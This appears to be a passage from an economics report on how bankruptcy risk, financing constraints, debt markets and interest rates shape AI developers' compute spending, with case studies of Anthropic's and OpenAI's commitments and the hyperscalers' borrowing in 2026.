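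A simplified case shows how much a one-year delay in demand matters. Suppose a company has $250 billion in cash and must order its computing for 2028 now. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that customers will want $1 trillion of its services that year, and a 20 per cent chance that this demand will come a year late, leaving it with $100 billion of sales in 2028. In an illustration by Amodei, half of a company's computing serves customers and each dollar of that half supports $3 of sales, so each dollar of computing supports up to $1.50 of sales overall. We ignore other costs and assume that nobody will lend the company money if sales are late.

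| Computing ordered for 2028 | Profit if demand is on time | Profit if demand is late | Expected profit | Cash left if demand is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $40 billion | $250 billion |
| $180 billion | $90 billion | −$80 billion | $56 billion | $170 billion |
| $300 billion | $150 billion | −$200 billion | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| $600 billion | $300 billion | −$500 billion | $140 billion | None: bankrupt |

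A company that ignored the risk of bankruptcy would order about $667 billion, enough to serve all the demand it expects. One as cautious as Kelly's gambler would order $180 billion. If expected demand in 2028 were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the first company would order ten times as much, but the cautious one would still order $180 billion, because it would lose just as much if that demand came a year late.

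The interviewer argued that because human wages come to about $50 trillion a year, someone who expected a country of geniuses within one to three years should want something like $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Anthropic's caution seemed to the interviewer to suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and replied that the industry as a whole was building about what the interviewer described. It was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and if that tripled each year it would add around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year, though only part of it would be Anthropic's.

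The simplified case also suggests that the interviewer inferred too much, because a company can place a modest order without having doubts about AGI. Even if the company were 99 per cent sure that demand would arrive on time, the cautious order would be about $342 billion, roughly half of what expected value alone would justify. Any order above $350 billion, the sum of its cash and its sales in a bad year, risks bankruptcy. The Kelly rule exaggerates how much this risk reduces the order, because it treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad, whereas Amodei accepted that Anthropic was running some risk.

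Amodei also argued that returns to research are logarithmic, so once a company spends $50 billion a year, another $20 billion improves its models only a little. This is a weaker reason for a small budget than the risk of bankruptcy. If the chance of reaching AGI also rose logarithmically with spending, a developer that did not fear bankruptcy should still spend in proportion to the prize, as we saw earlier. When the interviewer pointed out that a rival might buy $1 trillion of computing a year, Amodei granted that this would bring some gain but said that the rival might go bankrupt first.

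Amodei had also described the dilemma at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. The company therefore planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expected to beat about nine times in ten. If that scenario set the size of its orders, Anthropic was acting as though a dollar of unused computing cost it nine times as much as a dollar of missing computing. By contrast, the company in our earlier example feared shortages more than spare capacity, so it built enough data centres to cover demand 80 per cent of the time.

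This caution seems to have cost Anthropic money. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, ahead of even the tenfold path, and it was paying extra for short-term computing. Ordering more a year or two earlier would probably have been cheaper, but nobody at the company could have known that at the time.

The argument also implies that training spending could rise in a year when sales disappoint, until the company cuts its next order. In Amodei's account, the company chooses its total computing first, and whatever customers don't use is left for research. In the simplified case, a company that ordered $180 billion of computing would use $90 billion for research if demand arrived on time. If demand were late, the company would need only about $33 billion to serve customers and could use the other $147 billion for research.

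### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A chief executive preparing to sell shares has good reasons to sound prudent, so Anthropic's contracts are better evidence. The amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

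Other published totals are lower. A draft that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of commitments to six partners. After the October filing, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Anthropic signed more contracts during these weeks, but an earlier version of the prospectus already gave a comparable figure of $895.4 billion, so the counts probably differ mainly in what they include.

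Almazora reports that Anthropic owed about 80 per cent of the $518 billion whether or not it used the computing. Only a default can end the $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. The main exception to these fixed commitments is a deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, most of which either company can end with 90 days' notice. Sean notes that payments to the three big cloud companies also start only as they deliver the capacity, which protects Anthropic if a data centre is late but not if customer demand grows later than expected.

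In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn, just over 1 per cent of what it has agreed to pay suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would reduce the mismatch.

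However, the company has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received another $91.6 billion from its public share sale and about $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven suppliers and partners, bringing its cash to about $249 billion before fees. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in another $289 billion. Together, the cash and revenue would exceed its obligations to the end of 2030 by about $86 billion. That would leave $20 billion a year for staff and everything else, roughly what it spends on them in cash today.

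Anthropic could probably survive four years without any growth, though it would have little left for the payments due after 2030. If its revenue fell by half and stayed there, its cash and sales would be nearly $60 billion short of its obligations by the end of 2030, even before other costs. These figures are consistent with Amodei's claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in trouble.

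The Kelly rule can't be applied exactly to Anthropic, because nobody can say precisely what its wealth or its stake is. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's value as $1.5 trillion, so its obligations to 2030 are about 30 per cent of its market value but 180 per cent of its cash. Cash is the safer measure, because the share price would collapse in the same circumstances that left Anthropic unable to pay. The obligations also overstate the stake, since the computing would still earn something in a bad year.

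### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI has published or leaked four different spending totals within a year. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as more moderate. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the forecast rose by a quarter in July, to $750 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that an OpenAI presentation from the same month gave a total of about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030.

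| Total | Date | What it covers | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Commitments for computing capacity | Eight years | $175 billion |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Target for compute | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | Forecast of compute spending | To 2030 | $150 billion |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

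The averages assume that the totals to 2030 cover five years. On that assumption, much of the cut in February was only a change in the period, because the total fell by 57 per cent but the yearly average fell by 31 per cent. If OpenAI had planned to spend more in the later years, the cut in its plans up to 2030 was smaller still. Stan warns that the rise to $856 billion may also be partly a matter of definition, because that figure includes infrastructure. Contracts are also hard to assign to years. 鲍 and 张 note in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that OpenAI's $138 billion agreement with Amazon runs for eight years and that its $250 billion promise to Microsoft has no published timetable.

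Money is a simpler explanation for the cut in OpenAI's target than a change in its beliefs about AGI. If those beliefs drove both the cut and the increase in July, OpenAI must have lost confidence over the winter and regained it by July. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, at about the time OpenAI lowered its target. The July increase is harder to interpret, because demand for computing and the abilities of AI models were both rising. In September OpenAI was still saying it was very short of computing.

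OpenAI's plan is also riskier than Anthropic's. The July presentation forecast that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that OpenAI's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) would total minus $278 billion over those years. If all of that growth came a year late, OpenAI would earn $36 billion for a second year and would not reach $350 billion until 2031, so its total revenue through 2030 would be $314 billion lower. Unless it cut its costs, the cash it needed would more than double.

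Something like this may have begun. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, almost unchanged since September and nearly a fifth below the company's forecast. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised its estimate of the cash it would use in 2026 from $25 billion to $45 billion since February, and that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have about $330 billion to spend between 2027 and 2030, less than half of what remains of the $750 billion.

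So far the shortfall has increased OpenAI's losses but has not reduced its computing plans, which were still estimated at $750 billion in early December. We should expect this in the short run whatever drives spending, because the company signed its contracts before it knew what its sales would be. The next revision of the plans will be more informative. A large cut while models kept improving would be good evidence that revenue and cash determine how much OpenAI spends.

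### Limited liability and other people's money

Companies can also have reasons to take more risk than expected value justifies. Shareholders have *limited liability*, which means they can lose only what they invested and lenders bear any further losses. Suppose shareholders put $20 billion into a project, and lenders put in $80 billion and are owed $88 billion. The project has a 20 per cent chance of returning $400 billion and otherwise returns nothing. It loses $20 billion on average, but the shareholders gain about $42 billion on average because the lenders lose about $62 billion. A developer funded this way might bet more than a payoff maximiser that owned the whole project.

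In the example, lenders would need to claim the entire $400 billion just to break even, so those who understood the odds would refuse. Limited liability therefore encourages large bets mainly when lenders misjudge the odds or have some other reason to lend.

Money from outside shareholders also reduces the risk of ruin, because it does not have to be paid back. Anthropic's cash grew about twelvefold between the end of 2025 and November 2026, and its computing commitments also grew greatly. A company following the Kelly rule would commit more as its cash grew, even if its opinion of AGI stayed the same. But Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly too, and its optimism may have grown, so we can't conclude that the extra cash caused the larger commitments.

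Suppliers have another reason to put money into developers, because the developers spend it on the suppliers' products. Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft all bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and Stan attributes the fall in OpenAI's expected cash needs, despite higher spending, largely to partners who finance much of the building. A supplier that makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of chips could lend a customer the full price, have only a 50 per cent chance of getting it back, and still break even on average, as long as nobody else would have bought the chips. In 2026, other customers would have bought them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could meet only about 70 per cent of demand, so a chipmaker that lent to a developer at risk of bankruptcy was giving up sales to customers who could pay at once.

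## How far finance limits spending

Anthropic chose to order less computing power than Amodei's forecasts implied. Another developer might want to spend much more but be unable to raise the money. A *financing constraint* is a limit on spending set by the funds a firm can raise, not by the return it expects. If financing constraints set training budgets, someone who knew exactly what AGI was worth to OpenAI could still badly misjudge how much OpenAI would spend.

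### Why outside money costs more

A company can pay for a project from its profits, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. In 1984 Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed that selling shares can be expensive for a good company, because its managers know more about it than investors do.

Suppose a company's managers know it is worth $1.5 trillion. Outsiders think $1.5 trillion and $500 billion are equally likely, so they value it at $1 trillion. The company could build a data centre for $100 billion that would be worth $120 billion. If it has the cash, its shareholders gain $20 billion. If it has to sell new shares at a price that outsiders consider fair, the buyers pay $100 billion for 8.9 per cent of a company that is really worth $1.62 trillion, a stake worth about $145 billion. The original shareholders end up about $25 billion worse off than if the company had built nothing, so the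 managers turn down a good project. Investors can work this out too, so they suspect that companies selling shares are overpriced and offer even less.

Borrowing causes less trouble, because a lender who is sure of repayment doesn't care which of the two values is right. Companies therefore tend to use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last, a pattern economists call the *pecking order*.

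If outside money is expensive, a company's investment should follow its cash flow. Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen tested this in 1988 on American manufacturers. They reasoned that firms paying almost no dividends probably needed all their cash, and found that these firms' investment followed cash flow about twice as strongly as that of firms paying high dividends.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales objected in 1997 that a firm's investment can follow its cash flow closely even when the firm is not short of money. They read the annual reports of the 49 low-dividend firms and concluded that in about 85 per cent of the years studied the firms could have invested more, because they had spare cash or unused credit. Investment followed cash flow most closely in the firms that seemed least short of money. High cash flow is often a sign that business is going well, which is itself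 a reason to invest. So the joint rise in Anthropic's revenue and computing bill is very weak evidence that a lack of money was holding it back.

### Whether returns or funds run out first

A more useful test is whether a company stops spending because the next dollar wouldn't pay for itself or because it can't get more money on reasonable terms.

The developer with the square-root curve and a $1 trillion prize had a best budget of $25 billion. Suppose it has only $20 billion of its own, and each outside dollar costs it $1.25. Once it has spent the $20 billion, another dollar would bring an expected return of about $1.12. That is enough to justify spending its own money but not outside money, so it stops there. If it had another $1 billion of its own, it would spend that too. If the prize grew by 10 per cent, it would still spend $20 billion. If the prize doubled, it would raise outside money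 and spend $64 billion, compared with $100 billion if outside money cost no more than its own.

Expensive finance therefore makes spending respond less to the value of AGI, but a large enough prize still raises spending. If investors refused to provide money at any price, the budget would stay at $20 billion however far the prize rose above about $900 billion.

Investors may refuse to fund a project because they think it will lose money, and they may be right. The research firm Gartner estimated that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and expected at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue by then. If investors declined to lend because they believed those figures, spending would still depend on the expected payoff, but as estimated by investors rather than the developer.

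### From cash to bonds

For years the largest technology companies had more cash than they wanted to invest. From 2023 onwards, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft split $800 billion of operating cash flow about evenly between capex and payments to shareholders, according to *Who will pay for the trillion dollar AI boom*, an Economist article reprinted by Westpac. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, puts hyperscalers' investment in data centres since 2023 at $500 billion to $600 billion and suggests that most of it came from retained earnings.

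This could help explain why American business investment kept rising through 2022 and 2023 even though the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, a puzzle discussed in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026). Higher rates matter much less to a company that doesn't need to borrow. But as Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) points out, the hyperscalers began to depend on outside money in 2026, so higher bond yields could now reduce their investment.

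Data centre builders invested almost all of their operating cash flow between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to a paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published on 19 November 2026. In an average quarter, they generated $197.5 billion of operating cash flow and invested $196.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). Their net borrowing was $30.2 billion a quarter, compared with $3.2 billion in the years up to 2018. The paper must use a wide definition of investment, since the hyperscalers' capex came to only $156 billion even in the first quarter of 2026.

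Investment can almost equal cash flow without a financing constraint like the one on the developer in our example, which spent exactly what it had. These companies were also paying shareholders 13.6 per cent of their operating cash flow, or about $27 billion a quarter, and in effect borrowing roughly that amount to do so. A company that had to give up good projects for lack of money would presumably cut those payments first. The companies had halved the share of cash flow that they paid out, but they were still paying out more than $100 billion a year that they could have cut.

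During 2026 the cash flow of several companies fell below their capex. The table combines figures from a Yahoo Finance report quoted on Econbrowser, from 冀 (2026), *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, and from Brill (2026), *Who pays for the AI revolution?*. Matt Brill manages corporate bonds at Invesco, which may own some of these companies' debt.

| Company | Free cash flow | Bonds issued in 2026, up to late November |
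|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Minus $42.4 billion in the year to September | $63 billion, plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies |
| Alphabet | Negative in the second quarter, for the first time since it went public in 2004 | $45 billion, plus about $35 billion in foreign currencies |
| Meta | Barely positive in the second quarter | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | Firmly positive in the second quarter | None |
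| Oracle | Negative for the year, on S&P's forecast | $25 billion |

These bonds add up to about $229 billion. The hyperscalers issued a little over $100 billion in all of 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements. The figure for Microsoft is uncertain. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that the company raised $25 billion in debt, which Brill may have left out because it was a different kind of borrowing.

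In September, the credit rating agency S&P forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and AI between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). S&P expected all six to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

Brill expects a similar path, with the hyperscalers' free cash flow falling to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027. Since their capex that year should be more than $1 trillion, operating cash flow would pay for about four fifths of it. After the end of 2024 the companies' debts grew by $365 billion, but their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose by $323 billion. The St. Louis paper found that the ten technology companies it studied owed about 25 per cent of the value of their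 assets in early 2026, down from nearly 30 per cent in 2023. Other American companies owed about 34 per cent. On these measures, the strongest companies could borrow a lot more.

### Debt that stays off the balance sheet

Those measures leave out a growing kind of borrowing. A hyperscaler and some investors set up a new company, which borrows, builds a data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. The debt belongs to the new company, but lenders rely on the hyperscaler's rent for repayment. The BIS study called this "shadow borrowing".

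*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how Meta financed its $30 billion Hyperion data centre. Meta sold 80 per cent of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the cost. Meta agreed to rent the site from 2029 in four-year terms, for up to 20 years. If it leaves early, the owners sell the part it no longer wants, and Meta has to make up any shortfall below an agreed price. Either way, the lenders should get their money back. But under American accounting rules, Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future rent nor the guarantee.

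Beignet pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through its rent. Meta was therefore willing to pay about $270 million extra a year at first to keep $27 billion of debt off its books. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta wanted to protect its credit rating and the high share price that comes with owning little heavy infrastructure. This suggests that large companies face some financial limit long before lenders turn them away.

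Moody's, another rating agency, found that hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Mark Habib of S&P said in October 2026 that hyperscalers were also backing large developments and smaller AI companies with guarantees that might not appear in their disclosures or in the deals that S&P rates. S&P had no estimate of how much debt this involved.

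Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, provide much of the money for such projects. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), also from the BIS, found that these funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies have grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

### Meta's credit outlook

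On 30 October 2026 S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, a warning that it might lower the company's credit rating. It cited Meta's negative cash flow and uncertainty about its plans for capital spending. 冀 adds that S&P saw only limited ways for Meta to earn money from AI, and that Amazon's debts were also close to the level at which S&P would consider lowering its rating.

Meta had already announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. It had turned to cash, bonds, off-balance-sheet borrowing and finally equity, which is roughly the order that pecking-order theory predicts. A committee of its board wrote in a filing that Meta had enough capital for its current needs but should raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market", and described an "increasingly challenging environment for raising capital".

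Meta raised money before it needed to because it expected money to become scarcer, whereas a company that couldn't pay for its plans would have cut them. This is more consistent with finance slowing spending than capping it. However, Meta was about to sell $95 billion of shares, so it would have been unlikely to tell buyers if it were desperate for money.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

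OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they could not support financing on this scale alone and in effect rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness by buying computing from them. Chipmakers and cloud companies also help developers more directly, by investing in them or guaranteeing their debts. Critics call this *circular financing*, because the developers spend the money on their backers' products.

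A company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank is building a data centre with eight gigawatts of capacity on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. OpenAI will rent it, and Nvidia will supply the chips and guarantee a lease worth about $100 billion. TeraWulf runs a data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a young company that sells the computing to AI developers. Alphabet guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent and has received shares in TeraWulf. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing from it.

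Guarantees like these can save a weak borrower a lot of money. EconoTimes has reported a yield of 15 per cent on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has a much lower credit rating than Meta. Beignet's yield is 6.58 per cent, which on $10 billion of debt would save about $840 million a year.

The supplier takes on a risk that a bank has declined or would charge a lot to bear. This can be sensible. Myers and Majluf argue that outside money is expensive because outsiders know too little, and Nvidia probably knows more about demand for AI chips than any bank does. But Nvidia's profit on each sale can also lead it to accept risks that an independent lender would not. Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees when demand for AI was falling, and its own sales would be falling at the same time.

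Circular financing makes it harder to tell how much money independent investors would provide. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on chips, the developer appears to have raised $10 billion, but no independent investor has judged its plans worth funding. Ma reports Bank of America's view that capital was still ample for strong companies and for projects backed by suppliers. It is unclear what would happen to the supplier-backed projects without that support.

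### What lenders can gain from AGI

The move from cash and shares to debt also changes which outcomes matter to funders. In our first example, a $10 billion programme has a 2 per cent chance of winning $1 trillion, an expected value of $20 billion. A lender who financed it at 7 per cent interest would receive $10.7 billion if it succeeded and nothing otherwise, or about $214 million on average. To break even, the lender would have to be promised $500 billion, half the prize.

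A larger payoff from AGI wouldn't help, because the lender would get $10.7 billion whether AGI were worth $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Lenders care whether a company can repay from ordinary sales, rents or other businesses. The more a company relies on lenders, the less the value of AGI can influence its spending, unless it convinces them that customers will pay before AGI arrives.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and other companies 6.1. The funds therefore seemed to consider AI loans about as risky as any others, while AI companies' share prices implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the rewards. But both the loan rates and the share prices could be right, because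 a company can have an average chance of going bankrupt and a small chance of becoming enormously valuable, and only its shareholders would gain from that increase in value.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. The company had asked investors to commit by 30 October, but some reduced their commitments as AI shares fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It secured about $11 billion at first, and CNBC reported a total of $15 billion by 12 November (cited in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). At the start of December the round was still not full, and OpenAI had given investors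 more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion privately when it published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest stock market listing ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The amount sold later rose to $91.6 billion, probably because the banks running the sale took up an option on extra shares. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17 per cent, while American share indexes were at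 seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New money, autumn 2026 | $11 billion to $15 billion of a $20 billion target | $91.6 billion from the listing and $26.0 billion privately |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion, almost unchanged since September | $68 billion in the third quarter, up 47 per cent on the second |
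| Latest reported quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Accounts | Private | Published |

Belief in AGI alone doesn't explain why Anthropic raised several times as much as OpenAI. Both say they are building it, and Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic's listing because they rely on similar investors. The falling market doesn't explain the difference either, since shares had fallen further by the time Anthropic raised its money. The obvious difference is in their current business. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales, if its quarterly revenue was about a quarter of the annualised figure, while Anthropic was losing about three cents. According to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI's loss in that quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating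 losses since its founding.

However, revenue could matter to investors as a sign of a company's chances of building AGI. A company whose models sell well may be more likely to build AGI first, and one that loses less money is more likely to survive until AGI arrives. An investor who cared only about AGI might have preferred Anthropic for those reasons. The contrast therefore shows that investors wanted more than a shared belief that AGI would be valuable, but not that they ignored AGI.

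Investors also knew less about OpenAI than about Anthropic. They complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque, and in September the company had told them its annualised revenue was nearly $20 billion lower than they had heard. Anyone could read Anthropic's accounts, including the unflattering parts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, called Anthropic a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk" for its commitments. Myers and Majluf's argument implies that investors will demand a lower price from a company they know less about, as they did with OpenAI. Public shares are also easier to sell than private ones, which alone would make Anthropic's more attractive.

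The shortage of money has not yet reduced OpenAI's spending. The missing $10 billion is about 1 per cent of its planned $750 billion of computing, and the company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. But it expected to use $278 billion more cash than it generated between 2026 and 2030. Even if it fills the smaller round, it will probably have to raise another $80 billion to $100 billion by 2030, and more if revenue misses its forecast again. OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027. If that sale goes badly, it will probably have to cut its plans, even if it still expects a large payoff from AGI.

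Anthropic, by contrast, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After the listing and the private sale it had about $249 billion, enough to pay for research and training at the third quarter's likely rate, about $6.6 billion a quarter, for more than nine years. A shortage of money therefore can't have limited its training budget in late 2026. The risk of a later shortage could partly explain why the company holds so much cash, since a developer that expects investors to disappear in a bad year has to raise money before then.

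### What happened when money became tighter

Autumn 2026 brought a mild version of the test we suggested at the start, a credit squeeze that leaves opinions of AGI unchanged. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007, and AI shares fell. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and Jensen Huang said that demand from smaller cloud companies was "off the charts" but capital was scarce. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, cite a survey in which almost 40 per cent of fund managers thought hyperscalers' capital spending was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

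The largest companies raised their spending plans anyway. Ma reports that by early November a handful of hyperscalers expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon had raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion in February to $220 billion, and was arranging to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it was buying.

Investors also provided more money than ever. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in debt and equity by June, more than double the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In August Goldman Sachs was tracking nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt issued during the year, and Morgan Stanley, which used a broader definition, forecast nearly $570 billion (dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*, 2026).

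Lenders were charging companies with good credit ratings very little extra for risk. A *credit spread* is the difference between the interest rate a company pays and the rate on safe government debt. Brill puts the average spread for these companies in the high 70s of basis points, or a little under 0.8 percentage points. 冀 cites Goldman Sachs analysts who considered this close to the lowest level since 2000. Spreads on the hyperscalers' bonds widened between September 2025 and July 2026 as the hyperscalers borrowed more, but stayed low.

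Even a much wider spread might reduce the hyperscalers' spending only a little. In the Wachters' calculation, a dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, mostly because it loses value quickly. If investors wanted a return one percentage point higher, it would have to earn 41 cents. So finance would limit this spending mainly if lenders refused to lend, as the European bank was close to doing.

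Companies order chips and start buildings long before they pay for them, so capex in late 2026 partly reflects decisions they made when money was easier to get. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's, thought AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed this high for more than another quarter or two. The 2027 budgets will be better evidence of how far finance limits spending, especially if S&P is right that none of the six companies will be able to cover its capex from its own cash.

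Weaker borrowers already pay more to borrow. CoreWeave had to offer far higher yields than a hyperscaler, and Oracle's spreads widened as investors questioned its spending. Brill says lenders increasingly want faster repayment, more collateral and finished data centres instead of ones under construction. A hyperscaler can pay for construction from its cash flow and borrow once the data centre is running, but a smaller company may not be able to start building. Even so, lenders were still funding riskier companies. AI infrastructure accounted for 20 per cent of new high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, compared with 5 per cent in 2025.

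Finance has not limited the hyperscalers' spending. Up to the end of 2026, it seems to have changed where their money came from more than how much they spent. It could soon limit OpenAI, whose plans depend on tens of billions of dollars from investors it was struggling to persuade. Cotra guessed in 2020 that a large technology company could borrow $100 billion to $500 billion if it wanted to build a transformative model. Amazon's bonds and new loan facility total as much as $179 billion in a single year, so her guess about how much lenders would provide looks reasonable. But Amazon could borrow that much because it has a huge retail business and cloud customers who pay every month. A company that had only a good chance of building AGI would have had to sell shares instead.

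## What investors' prices say about AGI

AI developers depend on investors, who have their own views on what AGI would be worth and how soon it might arrive. Outsiders cannot see these views directly, but the views affect what investors will pay for bonds and shares. If most investors believed the boldest AGI forecasts, some of those prices should look very unusual.

### Interest rates and growth

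The *real interest rate* is what a lender earns after inflation. The Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, links it to how fast people expect to get richer:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and γ is how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather borrow against their future income than save now, so interest rates rise. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone became certain that growth would be 10 per cent, the real rate would be 11 per cent.

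The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real rates whether investors expect it to bring growth or extinction. This makes interest rates a better test of whether investors expect transformative AI than share prices, which would rise with some optimistic expectations but fall with fears of extinction.

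Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 per cent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could make large profits by betting that rates would rise.

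Halperin made the argument again in March 2026 on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 per cent, the highest in more than 20 years but still within its normal range. People in San Francisco were investing tens of billions of dollars because they believed another industrial revolution was close, but Halperin saw no sign that bond investors agreed.

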